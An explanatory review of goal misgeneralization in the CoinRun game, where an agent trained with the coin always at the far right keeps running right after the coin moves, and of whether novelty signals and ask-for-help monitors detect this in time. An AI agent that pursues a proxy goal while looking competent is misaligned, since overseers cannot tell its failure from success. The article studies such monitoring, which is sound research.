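# CoinRun and other goal misgeneralization cases: which novelty signals would have caught the break between reward and its correlates?

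## What happened when the coin was moved in CoinRun?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game where a character runs through a level to fetch a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, beside the end wall, then moved the coin. The agent kept running to the far right, often without collecting the coin.

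One possible safeguard against such failures is a novelty signal, a number that a monitoring program computes while the agent runs and that should rise when a situation differs from training. A human player would immediately see that the coin was in an odd place. How the game works, how the agent learned and what went wrong determine whether a program would have detected this in time for someone to stop the agent before it ran past the coin.

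### The agent and the game

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode. The training distribution describes which situations appear in training episodes and how often, and the test distribution describes the same for evaluation. When the two differ, researchers call the test "out of distribution".

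The original CoinRun agent learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method. Its network has two parts, an actor and a critic, on top of a shared image-processing stage. The actor gives each available action a probability, and the critic estimates the reward still to come as a single number. During training, the agent plays for a while, and PPO compares what followed each action with what the critic had predicted. It then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. PPO limits how far one update can shift these probabilities, which keeps learning stable, and it also adjusts the critic's estimates towards the rewards the agent received. The critic never chooses an action, so the actor can run alone after training, but a monitor could still read the critic's estimate.

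*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to study overfitting, in which agents master their training levels but fail on others. A program generates each level from a numeric seed, so the supply of levels is practically endless. The character starts at the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles, which kill it on contact, to reach a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps; a good player needs between 50 and 500. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and some overfitting remained even at 16,000. The test levels came from the same distribution as the training levels, with new layouts but the coin still at the far right, so the study could not show what an agent would do if the coin were somewhere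 else.

CoinRun later became one of the 16 games in the Procgen benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In this version, the observation is a 64 by 64 pixel colour image (12,288 numbers), and the agent has 15 possible actions.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun for 200 million time steps. The coin was always next to the right-hand wall, and reaching it gave a reward of 10, while everything else gave 0. The network had no memory and received one frame at a time, so any response to the coin had to come from the current image. Future reward was discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin 200 steps away was worth about 8.2 instead of 10. Because only the coin gives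 reward, a well-trained critic in effect estimates how likely the agent is to reach it and how soon.

Langosco and colleagues tested the agent on levels where the coin was at a random place that the character could reach. The agent, which had not trained on these levels, still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random seeds behaved the same way. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned something like "move right" instead of "move to the coin". They acknowledge that other descriptions also fit, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left. A further test, with a wall that the character could walk through, favoured "move right" for the actor, but the critic seemed to assign value to the wall.

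Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) got the same result in *Goal Misgeneralization* with another learning algorithm, a network with memory, and almost 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues had. They averaged over ten training runs and tested each on 1,000 episodes. With the coin in the middle of the level, their agent also went to the end and typically ignored the coin. So neither the first agent's lack of memory nor a shortage of levels can explain the result.

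### Two explanations for the same rewards

Touching the coin is the causal feature of the reward, because changing the coin alone changes the reward. The end wall, and the far right of the level in general, are spurious correlates, which accompanied the reward in training but do not affect it. Anyone who can edit the game can check this by moving either the coin or the wall and leaving the other in place. Nobody did this during training, so every rewarded episode ended with the character at both the coin and the right-hand end of the level.

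Write $R$ for the reward function that pays for touching the coin and $R'$ for one that pays for reaching the right-hand end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, who repeated the experiment, state the ambiguity in terms of policies. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the training levels, $\mathcal{E}'$ the test levels, $\pi$ the agent's policy, and $\pi^R$ a policy that maximises $R$. Goal misgeneralization then means that

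$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

The agent, the coin-seeker and the end-seeker all behave roughly the same way on the training levels, but on the test levels the agent matches only the end-seeker. Reaching the end is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that rests on a spurious correlate and still earns nearly full reward in training. Moving the coin is a decoupling because the causal feature (the coin) and its correlate (the end of the level) no longer occur together.

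When $R$ and $R'$ agree on the training levels, the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm determines which one the agent learns to pursue. Inductive bias is their tendency to arrive at some solutions sooner than others. Training on another million levels with the coin beside the wall wouldn't change this, because $R$ and $R'$ would agree on those too. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn a proxy instead of the real goal because the proxy relies on simpler features or gives feedback more often along the way. Both reasons are plausible for running right, which needs little more than a steady preference for a few actions, and the CoinRun result doesn't distinguish between them.

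Langosco and colleagues list varied training levels as a precondition for the failure, because an agent trained on a handful of levels tends to memorise sequences of moves, which fail as soon as anything changes. Procedural generation varied the platforms, enemies and obstacles, so the CoinRun agent learned skills robust enough to reach the wrong place in new levels. But the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the one relationship that mattered for the goal never varied.

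The reward was correctly specified. As Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin, which is exactly what the designers wanted. Unwanted behaviour scores well under a badly specified reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward that trained it when the coin is moved. The problem came from the training data, which contained no levels with the coin and the wall apart. Including even a small share of such levels reduces the problem considerably.

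### The definition and its loose end

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case in which an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. Shah and colleagues give a clear example of a capability failure. They took an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world and turned its image upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map, and nobody could say what goal it was pursuing instead.

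The distinction matters for safety because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do far more damage than a helpless one. Its failure is also harder to spot than a stuck character's, because a character that dodges every enemy on its way to the end wall looks just like one that is succeeding.

To make "acts capably towards some goal" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

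$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

The first is the probability of the path if an agent pursuing one of many possible reward functions $R$ produced it. The second is its probability if it came from a "device" $d$, a rule for choosing actions that was not shaped by any goal. The weights $\eta$ measure how plausible each reward function or device was beforehand. A policy counts as goal-misgeneralizing if its test reward is low and the first probability is larger on average over its paths.

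The paper tests this in a 20-by-20 grid, using scripted paths that imitate each kind of behaviour. It scores each explanation by the negative logarithm of the path's probability, where lower is better. A path that led competently to the wrong square scored 14.1 under the goal-directed explanation and 30 under the device explanation. A path that imitated a capability failure scored 72 and 69, so the device explanation fit slightly better. This is a sanity check on a toy problem more than a usable test. The paper says the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and the verdict on CoinRun rests on watching the agent and counting outcomes.

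The same exercise exposes a weakness in the definition. A robust policy that always finds the right square also came out as clearly goal-directed, as it should. Only the requirement that reward be low separates it from the policy that goes to the wrong square, and the definition doesn't specify how low. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but not low reward, and that Shah and colleagues fix no reference value either. Marklund and colleagues propose drawing the line between helpful and harmful at the value that results if nobody deploys the agent. That works poorly for CoinRun, because without an agent nobody collects any coins, so an agent that stumbles on a few would count as an improvement. The threshold for this game should instead be what an agent would score if the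 coin didn't affect its behavior.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough for it to do so. Otherwise, they argue, the failure is one of capability. Their definition describes behaviour and does not require the network to contain anything like a represented goal or a desire. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the core idea of an agent that performs competently but pursues unintended goals out of distribution, and extends the study to more than 100 ways of training an agent, each with over 250 unfamiliar environments.

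### Counting coins

Counting how often the agent gets the coin is misleading, because a character that runs from one end of a level to the other will often bump into the coin on the way. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained collected the coin in more than half of the altered levels. This does not show that it had half learned the right goal, since a crude script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right came within four percentage points of it. When they looked at individual runs, they found the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

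A success rate therefore needs a coin-blind baseline, an estimate of how often an agent would hit the coin if it ignored it. The script is an imperfect baseline because it also differs from the trained agent in skill. An agent that avoids lava gets further into the level and so runs into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this explains their agent's small lead. They may well be right, but the comparison with the script can't confirm it.

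Making the coin invisible is the better control. Shah and colleagues ran their original agent on the altered levels with a visible coin and again with an invisible one, and the rewards were nearly identical. The agent was equally skilled in both conditions, so it must have earned its reward almost entirely by accident. Langosco and colleagues also computed how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would collect it. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so it may have been weakly drawn to the coin. The two groups trained different networks with different algorithms, so little can be concluded from the difference between their results. Raw scores are not comparable across papers either. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores are quite different from those of Langosco and colleagues, one of whom confirmed to them that the baselines were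 different.

A missed coin can also mean that the character died early. Langosco and colleagues therefore count a case of goal misgeneralization only when the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use a more general version of this check in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In a maze where a mouse should find cheese but may have learned to go to a corner, they also score each agent with a reward of 1 for first reaching the corner, which is not used in training. A low cheese score suggests the wrong goal if the corner score is high, and lost skill if the corner score is also low.

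They also evaluate separately on distinguishing levels, where even optimal pursuit of the proxy goal can earn clearly less true reward than is possible. Many CoinRun levels with a moved coin may not be distinguishing. If the coin lies on the only path to the right, an agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the end of the level both pick it up, so we can't tell from that level which goal the agent has. A novelty signal might still rise there, correctly, because the coin was never in that place during training, but the alarm would not have prevented any loss of reward.

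## What must a warning signal register, and when must it fire?

An alarm is useful only in levels where pursuing the wrong goal reduces the agent's reward, so a standard for alarms must first identify those levels.

### Levels where the wrong goal costs reward

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* classifies levels by comparing the policies that are best for the true goal with those that are best for the proxy goal. Let $\theta$ be a level, and let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in it, meaning the discounted reward that the policy collects on average under the coin reward $R$. $V^{R'}(\pi;\theta)$ is the same quantity under the end-of-level reward $R'$. A level is non-distinguishing if

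$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R'}(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Each "arg max" is the set of policies with the highest return, so the condition holds when every policy that is best at reaching the end is also best at getting the coin. The CoinRun training levels approximately meet this condition because the quickest route to the wall is also the quickest route to the coin beside it.

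A level is distinguishing, for a chosen margin $C\ge 0$, if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible true return:

$$\exists\,\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V^{R'}(\pi';\theta)\ \text{ such that }\ V^{R}(\pi;\theta)<\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C.$$

Suppose the coin lies on a ledge 100 steps from the start, and the quickest route to the end runs underneath. At CoinRun's discount factor of 0.999 per step, an agent that climbs to the coin earns about 9.05, while one that heads straight for the end earns 0. The level is therefore distinguishing for any margin below 9.05. With a margin of $C=0$, every level falls into one class or the other, but with a larger margin, levels where pursuing the proxy goal loses only a little reward belong to neither.

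A proxy-distinguishing shift is an increase in the share of distinguishing levels, from $\alpha$ in training to $\beta$ in deployment. The paper uses this definition to prove which training objectives allow goal misgeneralization. In the original CoinRun experiment, $\alpha$ was 0 and $\beta$ was the share of test levels in which an end-seeker could miss reward because the coin had moved.

An ideal alarm would fire on distinguishing levels and on no others. A moved object doesn't always make a level distinguishing. In the paper's cheese maze, a level with the cheese away from its usual corner but walled off is non-distinguishing, because no policy can earn reward there. This case doesn't arise in the CoinRun test, where the character could always reach the coin.

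The formal definition also includes some levels in which the trained agent would do fine. If the coin blocks the only way to the right, no policy can reach the end, because touching the coin ends the episode. All policies then tie for best under $R'$, even one that stands still and never gets the coin, so the level counts as distinguishing. The trained agent, however, would run right and take the coin. This is why the paper's full term is "possibly" distinguishing. An alarm should be judged by whether the policy in use would lose reward.

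No monitor can apply this definition directly, because it would need both reward functions and the best policies for each. A novelty signal is a substitute that works only to the extent that unfamiliar levels are also the ones where the agent loses reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents with standard training still went to the corner until roughly 10% of their training levels were distinguishing, so an agent can lose reward on a level that isn't new.

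### New combinations of familiar features

The coin and the end wall both appear throughout CoinRun training, so what is new in a test level is seeing one without the other. In an invented example, a detector receives two facts about each frame: whether the coin is visible and whether the wall is. Of 1,000 training frames, 100 show both and 900 show neither. After the coin is moved, 10 of 1,000 test frames show both, 90 show only the coin, 90 show only the wall and 810 show neither.

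The coin appears in 100 of the 1,000 frames both before and after the move, and so does the wall. A detector that tracks how often each feature appears registers no change, because only how often they appear together has changed. The wall accompanied the coin every time in training but one time in ten in the test, as expected if the two were unrelated.

A detector that tracks the pairing can score each frame by its surprise, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of that combination according to the training frames. Surprise is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A combination that never occurred would have a probability of zero and infinite surprise. Add-one smoothing prevents this by adding one imaginary frame to each of the four combinations, which brings the total to 1,004. The surprise of a coin without a wall, of both together and of neither is then

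$$-\log_2\tfrac{1}{1004}\approx 10.0,\qquad -\log_2\tfrac{101}{1004}\approx 3.3,\qquad -\log_2\tfrac{901}{1004}\approx 0.16.$$

A wall without a coin scores the same 10 bits as a coin without a wall. The table compares this joint detector with two weaker ones. One adds separate scores for the coin and the wall, and the other gets no information about the coin.

| Frame shows | Training frames | Test frames | Surprise, joint | Surprise, separate and added | Surprise, wall alone |
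|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Coin only | 0 | 90 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 0.15 |
| Wall only | 0 | 90 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Neither | 900 | 810 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Adding separate scores for each feature ranks the combinations in the wrong order. The familiar pair scores highest, at 6.6 bits, because each of its features is rare and the detector scores them as if they were independent. Both new combinations score lower. The average score per frame is 0.94 bits in both training and the test, while the joint detector's average rises from 0.47 to 1.95 bits.

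The same problem occurs in commercial data. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested methods for detecting changes in data from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They describe tests that take one feature at a time as "strictly blind to changes in correlation structure". *Feature Shift Detection* (2021) makes a similar argument about security, using the example of an attacker who replays a sensor's readings from the previous day so that their overall distribution looks right. The paper proposes testing each feature's distribution given the values of all the others.

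In the frame example, the share of coin frames that also show the wall falls from 100% to 10%, and the share of wall frames that also show the coin falls by the same amount. A conditional test should therefore flag both features, but it wouldn't show which one had moved or which one mattered to the reward.

Most of these tests compare whole samples. One CoinRun level lasts at most a few hundred frames, and the coin may be visible in only a few of them. A test that needs a large sample would therefore probably detect the change only after the agent had failed in several levels. To stop the agent within a level, a monitor has to score single frames or short runs of them.

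Factory inspection is closer to this, because a detector there has to check one photograph at a time. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) study products whose parts may each look normal but not belong together, such as a juice bottle with the wrong fruit icon. The bottles contain cherry, orange or banana juice, and each should carry the matching icon. Efe and Temizel warn that if all correct bottles form a single class in training, a classifier may learn that every icon and every juice colour is normal, and then miss a bottle with the wrong icon. To prevent this, they first cluster the normal images and give each cluster its own class, which ties each icon to its juice.

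Detecting novelty is harder in the real game than in the frame example for two reasons. First, a frame can show both the coin and the wall with several squares between them. The joint detector scores such a frame as ordinary because it registers only whether each is present, so it would also need the distance between them. Second, with more features, almost every frame of a new level could look new. Twenty yes-or-no features have over a million combinations, and 1,000 training frames can cover at most 1,000 of those. A raw CoinRun frame has thousands of features. A usable detector therefore has to learn which combinations are worth modelling, which is unnecessary in the example because the right two features are given.

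### A missing coin and a new background

The last column of the table gives the scores when the detector's input leaves out the coin. This can happen if a monitor reads the agent's latent representation, the numbers that the network computes from an observation before choosing an action. If these numbers don't encode the coin, a coin in the middle of the level scores 0.15 bits, the same as empty ground, and a wall without a coin scores 3.3 bits, the same as the wall in training. Neither new combination looks unusual, and a better statistical model can't help, because frames that differ only in the coin produce identical inputs.

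The agent's confidence may be no better as a signal. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes invariant features, which determine an image's correct label, from environmental features, which help predict the label only in some settings. It shows that a classifier can assign unfamiliar inputs to a known class with high confidence, so a detector that looks for low confidence misses them. The paper studied classifiers, but by analogy the CoinRun agent could be as confident about running past a misplaced coin as it was about any move in training.

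A detector can also react strongly to changes that don't affect reward. Suppose it also tracks a third fact about each frame, whether the background has a colour that never appeared in training. The count for this is 0 in 1,000, so after smoothing, a frame with a new colour has a surprise of $-\log_2(1/1002)$, again about 10 bits. The coin is still beside the wall and the agent still collects it, so the alarm is false as far as reward is concerned.

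More training data wouldn't separate the misplaced coin from the new colour. The 10 bits reflect the number of training frames, not the importance of the change. With a million frames, both would score about 20 bits.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to describe what the score leaves out. They separate the component of the environment that changed from the effects that show up in the data. They list five components:

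- the distribution of starting states
- the way in which states produce observations
- the way in which the agent's policy is carried out
- the rules by which one state leads to the next
- the reward mechanism

Moving the coin changes the starting states, while a new background colour most naturally counts as a change in how states produce observations. The reward mechanism stays the same in both cases. A novelty signal measures only the effects of a change, and Wibowo and colleagues leave inferring an unknown source from its effects to future research. Even a correct diagnosis wouldn't be enough, because moving an enemy also changes the starting states but doesn't separate the coin from the wall.

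Efe and Temizel measured how much irrelevant changes can worsen a detector's performance. They tested CSAD and SALAD, two of the strongest existing detectors, which score a product image at least partly by its distance from normal images. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty product a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On unaltered images, CSAD's AUROC was 97.7% and SALAD's was 96.4%. When some of the images were darker or zoomed out, with every part still correct, CSAD's fell to 68.1% and SALAD's to 62.3%.

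Their own classifier trained on normal images and on edited images that broke a rule, such as two pins in a compartment meant for one. A version that had never trained on darker or zoomed-out pictures scored 93.2% on unaltered images and 92.5% on the mixed set. It could ignore the lighting because it had learned the difference between correct and incorrect products. But that knowledge came from a person's written description of a correct product, which a language model and an image editor turned into examples. A designer who could write the equivalent description for CoinRun would already know that the coin's position matters. The percentages apply to product photographs and don't measure how often a game detector would fail.

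Pullu and colleagues found a more extreme case with a test that checked each column of the Trendyol data separately and raised an alarm if any column had changed enough. Some columns resembled ID numbers and looked different in every sample because of how the samples were drawn. The test therefore always raised an alarm, and its true and false positive rates were both 100%. When one feature always looks new, this kind of alarm can't show whether any other feature has changed.

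### Three moments in a level

An alarm on the right level can still come too late. In a test level, the coin first comes into view away from the wall, then the agent passes it, and finally the agent reaches a wall with no coin beside it. Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the moment when the agent passes the coin:

$$L=t_{\text{pass}}-t_{\text{alarm}}.$$

Suppose a level lasts 200 frames. The coin comes into view at frame 80, and the agent passes it at frame 100 and reaches the wall at frame 200. An alarm at frame 82 has a lead time of 18 steps, and an alarm at the wall has a lead time of −100. A detector that responds to the coin's position can have a lead time of at most 20 steps here, because nothing before frame 80 shows that the coin has moved.

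Real margins may be much smaller. In an episode that Langosco and colleagues present as typical, the agent is at the end wall after about 35 steps.

The joint detector gives 10 bits to a coin without a wall and 10 bits to a wall without a coin, but only the first can come before the mistake. A detector that responded only to a wall without a coin would flag every failed level, but only after the mistake. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, where they let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help when it was uncertain about its next action. The agent asked most often at the far-right wall and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. They argue that a good method should recognise the anomaly as soon as it appears.

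A late alarm can still be useful in CoinRun. If the terrain lets the character go back, a supervisor who takes over at frame 200 could have it at the coin by about frame 300. The coin would then be worth 7.4 instead of 9.05 at frame 100, so the delay reduces the reward by less than a fifth. In a task where pursuing the wrong goal breaks something, an alarm with a negative lead time comes too late to prevent the damage. CoinRun scores under a supervisor can therefore make a late signal look more useful than it would be elsewhere.

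A positive lead time can also be luck. A detector that fires at random on 1% of frames would fire at least once in the first 100 frames in 63% of levels. It would fire during the 20 frames between the coin appearing and the agent passing it in only 18% of levels. Alarms before the coin is visible should count as false even if they happen to prompt useful help, and a fair test compares each detector with a random one that fires equally often.

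### The cost of false alarms

A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. Designers often use training data to set the threshold so that a chosen percentage of ordinary frames score above it. Trinh and colleagues did this for the signals based on the agent's choice of action, and the agent asked for help on a percentage of steps very close to the one they had chosen.

One per cent sounds strict, but a level has many frames. If each frame has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in a level of 200 frames is

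$$1-(1-0.01)^{200}\approx 0.87.$$

So 87% of ordinary levels would raise an alarm. The rate would be about 40% for 50-frame levels and over 99% for 500-frame levels.

Independence is a poor assumption for a video game, where each frame looks much like the last. Pullu and colleagues likewise don't rely on independence when they report their scans of sequential data, because neighbouring measurements are related. When frames are related, false alarms come in clusters. If each false alarm lasted for 20 frames, a level of 200 frames would contain about ten independent chances for one, and only about 10% of levels would raise a false alarm at the same rate of 1% per frame. The true figure for a given detector could lie anywhere between this and the figure that assumes independence, so experimenters should count false alarms per level as well as per frame.

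The problem is worse when failures are rare. If one level in 100 is distinguishing, and the detector flags every one of those but also raises false alarms in 87% of the other levels, only about one flagged level in 87 is distinguishing. A supervisor would soon stop paying attention to the alarms.

Again assuming independence, false alarms would fall to 5% of levels only if the detector misfired on no more than about one frame in 3,900. Even then, the alarm would be real in only about one in six of the levels where it fired. Waiting for several high scores in a row would remove isolated false alarms but not clustered ones, and it would delay the alarm. Requiring five consecutive frames would take four of the 20 steps of lead time in the example.

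### Three requirements

A novelty signal therefore has to satisfy three requirements, and an experimenter who can edit the game's frames can test for each of them.

The detector's input must represent both the coin and the wall. Erasing the coin from a frame should change that input. If it doesn't, the detector won't fire when the coin comes into view, whatever statistical method it uses.

The detector must also model the combination of the coin and the wall. Adding a coin to a frame from the middle of a level should raise its score much more than adding one beside the wall. If the score rises equally in both cases, the detector is responding to the coin alone, and it would have raised the same alarm on every successful training run.

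Finally, the signal must fire only for changes that are relevant to reward, so a new background colour shouldn't trigger it. A detector can't make this distinction from observations alone. Suppose a lamp had also hung beside the end wall in every training level, and someone then moved the lamp but left the coin in place. The frame counts for lamp and wall could be identical to those for coin and wall when the coin is moved, in which case every score computed from them would be identical too, yet the agent would still collect its reward. To tell the lamp from the coin, a detector needs some information about the reward, such as a set of candidate rewards, which are reward functions that fit all the training data but may disagree about a new frame.

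## Did the warning signals tried on CoinRun notice the misplaced coin?

In the most direct test so far, Trinh and colleagues tried seven novelty signals on a CoinRun agent in 2024, and none detected the misplaced coin when it came into view. Five of the seven did worse than asking a supervisor for help at random moments.

### How the test worked

Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two agents. The "weak" agent trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the far right. The "expert" trained on levels with the coin in random places and stood in for a human supervisor who knows the right goal. They then ran the weak agent on levels with moved coins and computed a novelty signal at every step. When the signal crossed a threshold, the expert chose one action before control returned to the weak agent. Each experiment covered 1,000 level seeds.

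Trinh and colleagues plotted average reward against the ask-for-help percentage, the share of time steps at which the agent hands the decision to an expert supervisor. They didn't penalize the agent for asking, because the cost of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications. One signal is better than another if the agent earns more reward with it at the same percentage. Comparing rewards alone would favour whichever signal made the agent ask most often, since the supervisor would then be playing most of the level.

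The thresholds were percentiles of each signal's values on the training levels, so the signals used no information about moved coins. With a threshold at the 20th percentile of the agent's highest action probability, for example, the agent asks whenever that probability is lower than in 80% of training frames.

### Five signals from the agent's choice of action

The last layer of the actor gives each action $a$ a number $z_a$, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities,

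$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}},$$

and the agent draws its action at random according to them. Trinh and colleagues expected that an agent in an unfamiliar situation would be unsure what to do and would spread its probability over several actions. They measured this in five ways.

Suppose an agent has three actions: run right, jump right and wait, with logits of 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities are then about 87%, 12% and 2%. Suppose the agent randomly samples the jump.

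| Signal | What it measures | Value in the example | The agent asks when it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Probability of the likeliest action | 0.87 | low |
| Maximum logit | Logit of the likeliest action | 5 | low |
| Sampled probability | Probability of the action drawn | 0.12 | low |
| Sampled logit | Logit of the action drawn | 3 | low |
| Entropy | Spread of the whole distribution, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log_2\pi(a\mid s)$ | 0.64 bits | high |

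Logits contain some information that probabilities don't. For example, adding 2 to all three logits would raise the maximum logit to 7 but leave the probabilities and the entropy unchanged. The two sampled signals also depend on chance, so the same frame can trigger a request one time and not another.

*Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) had already proposed using a policy's entropy to score how unfamiliar a state is. An entropy threshold separates familiar from unfamiliar states perfectly if every familiar state has lower entropy than every unfamiliar one. According to the paper, the two ranges are likely to overlap in practice. If the agent runs past a moved coin without hesitating, they may overlap almost completely.

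Low confidence can also have causes unrelated to novelty. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied a CoinRun agent with nine actions, three of which did nothing. Such an agent could put all its probability on doing nothing but split it evenly among those three actions. Its maximum probability would then be 0.33 and its entropy 1.6 bits, so it would look far less confident than the agent in the table.

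In the test by Trinh and colleagues, the weak agent earned more reward when it used any of the five signals to decide when to ask for help than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely. The five signals did not differ significantly from one another. This makes sense because they all summarise the same logits, so none of them can detect a misplaced coin that doesn't change the logits.

Most of these requests came at the far-right wall and few at the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise at the wall that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that touching the coin ended every successful training episode, so the agent rarely stood against the wall while the game went on, and training would not have favoured any particular action there. Under either explanation, the signal responded to the wall without a coin.

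### Deep SVDD on images and on the latent representation

Trinh and colleagues then tried two signals based on what the agent observed. Both used Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), an anomaly detector from 2018. It trains a separate network $\phi$ that turns each input $x$ into a point, and it tries to place all the training inputs as close as possible to a fixed centre $c$. The anomaly score of a new input is its distance from that centre, for instance

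$$s(x)=\lVert \phi(x)-c\rVert^2.$$

Training minimizes the average of this score over ordinary inputs. An input that lands far outside the resulting sphere counts as an anomaly. Trinh and colleagues trained the detector on observations from the weak agent's runs on ordinary levels. One version took the game image as input, and the other took the weak agent's latent representation from the layer just before the logits.

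Trinh and colleagues hoped that a coin in the middle of a level would score highly because no training frame showed a coin there, but the method doesn't guarantee this. To place all ordinary frames close together, $\phi$ has to suppress the differences between them, including whether a coin is visible. The detector could therefore learn to ignore coins. Its objective doesn't reward tracking which objects appear together, although the detector might happen to do so. This is an inference from how Deep SVDD works, since they did not examine what their detector had learned.

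The latent version led to clearly more reward than the action-based signals, but the image version led to barely more. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels to stand out against the background, the ground and the monsters. A coin of 5 by 5 pixels, for example, would fill 0.6% of the image.

The latent version asked for help throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin, so its better score did not come from detecting the coin.

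### Asking at random

An agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step significantly outperformed all five action-based signals and did about as well as Deep SVDD. The signals' improvement over no help at all therefore isn't evidence that they detected the misplaced coin, because the expert's actions help even when they come at random times.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking works because it brings in the expert early, before the agent goes wrong. The 200-frame level from the previous section shows how this could happen. The agent passes the coin at frame 100, and if it stays at the wall from frame 200 until the game ends the run after 1,000 steps, it spends 80% of the run there.

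In such a run, even an agent that asks at random makes most of its requests at the wall, so seeing the same pattern in the action-based signals is weak evidence about what triggered them. But an agent that asks at random 10% of the time also makes about ten requests before it passes the coin, two of them in the 20 frames when the coin is in view. A signal that triggered all 100 of its requests at the wall would trigger none before that point.

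The thresholds are another reason to think that the action-based signals triggered too few requests for help early in a level. The overall request rate stayed close to the rate set in training, so if the signals fired more often than average at the wall, they must have fired less often than average elsewhere, including the stretch where the expert could still have directed the character to the coin.

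Late signals also did worse because the expert takes only one action per request. If the expert takes 100 of the 800 steps at the wall, the weak agent takes the other 700 and will undo most of the expert's attempts to go back. Trinh and colleagues suggest longer handovers as future work. These might increase the reward achieved with action-based signals, although the signals would still fire after the mistake.

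### A wider comparison in 2025

Asking for help at random also did surprisingly well in a larger study. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, a benchmark for methods that decide when an agent should act alone and when it should hand control to an expert. The study compared 23 methods in 19 environments: 3 grid worlds, 11 Procgen games and 5 robot-arm tasks.

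Unlike the 2024 test, the benchmark penalises asking for help. For each step the expert takes, it deducts a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 8 points in a typical run of 100 steps, its average is 0.08 per step, and with $\alpha=0.5$ the deduction is 0.04 points for each step it takes. Danesh and colleagues vary $\alpha$ up to 1 and summarise each method by the area under the curve of its results.

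Asking for help at random, with a preset probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Signals based on the agent's action outputs significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of them, most clearly in the Procgen games and the robot-arm tasks. On CoinRun, however, Trinh and colleagues found that Deep SVDD did better than these signals.

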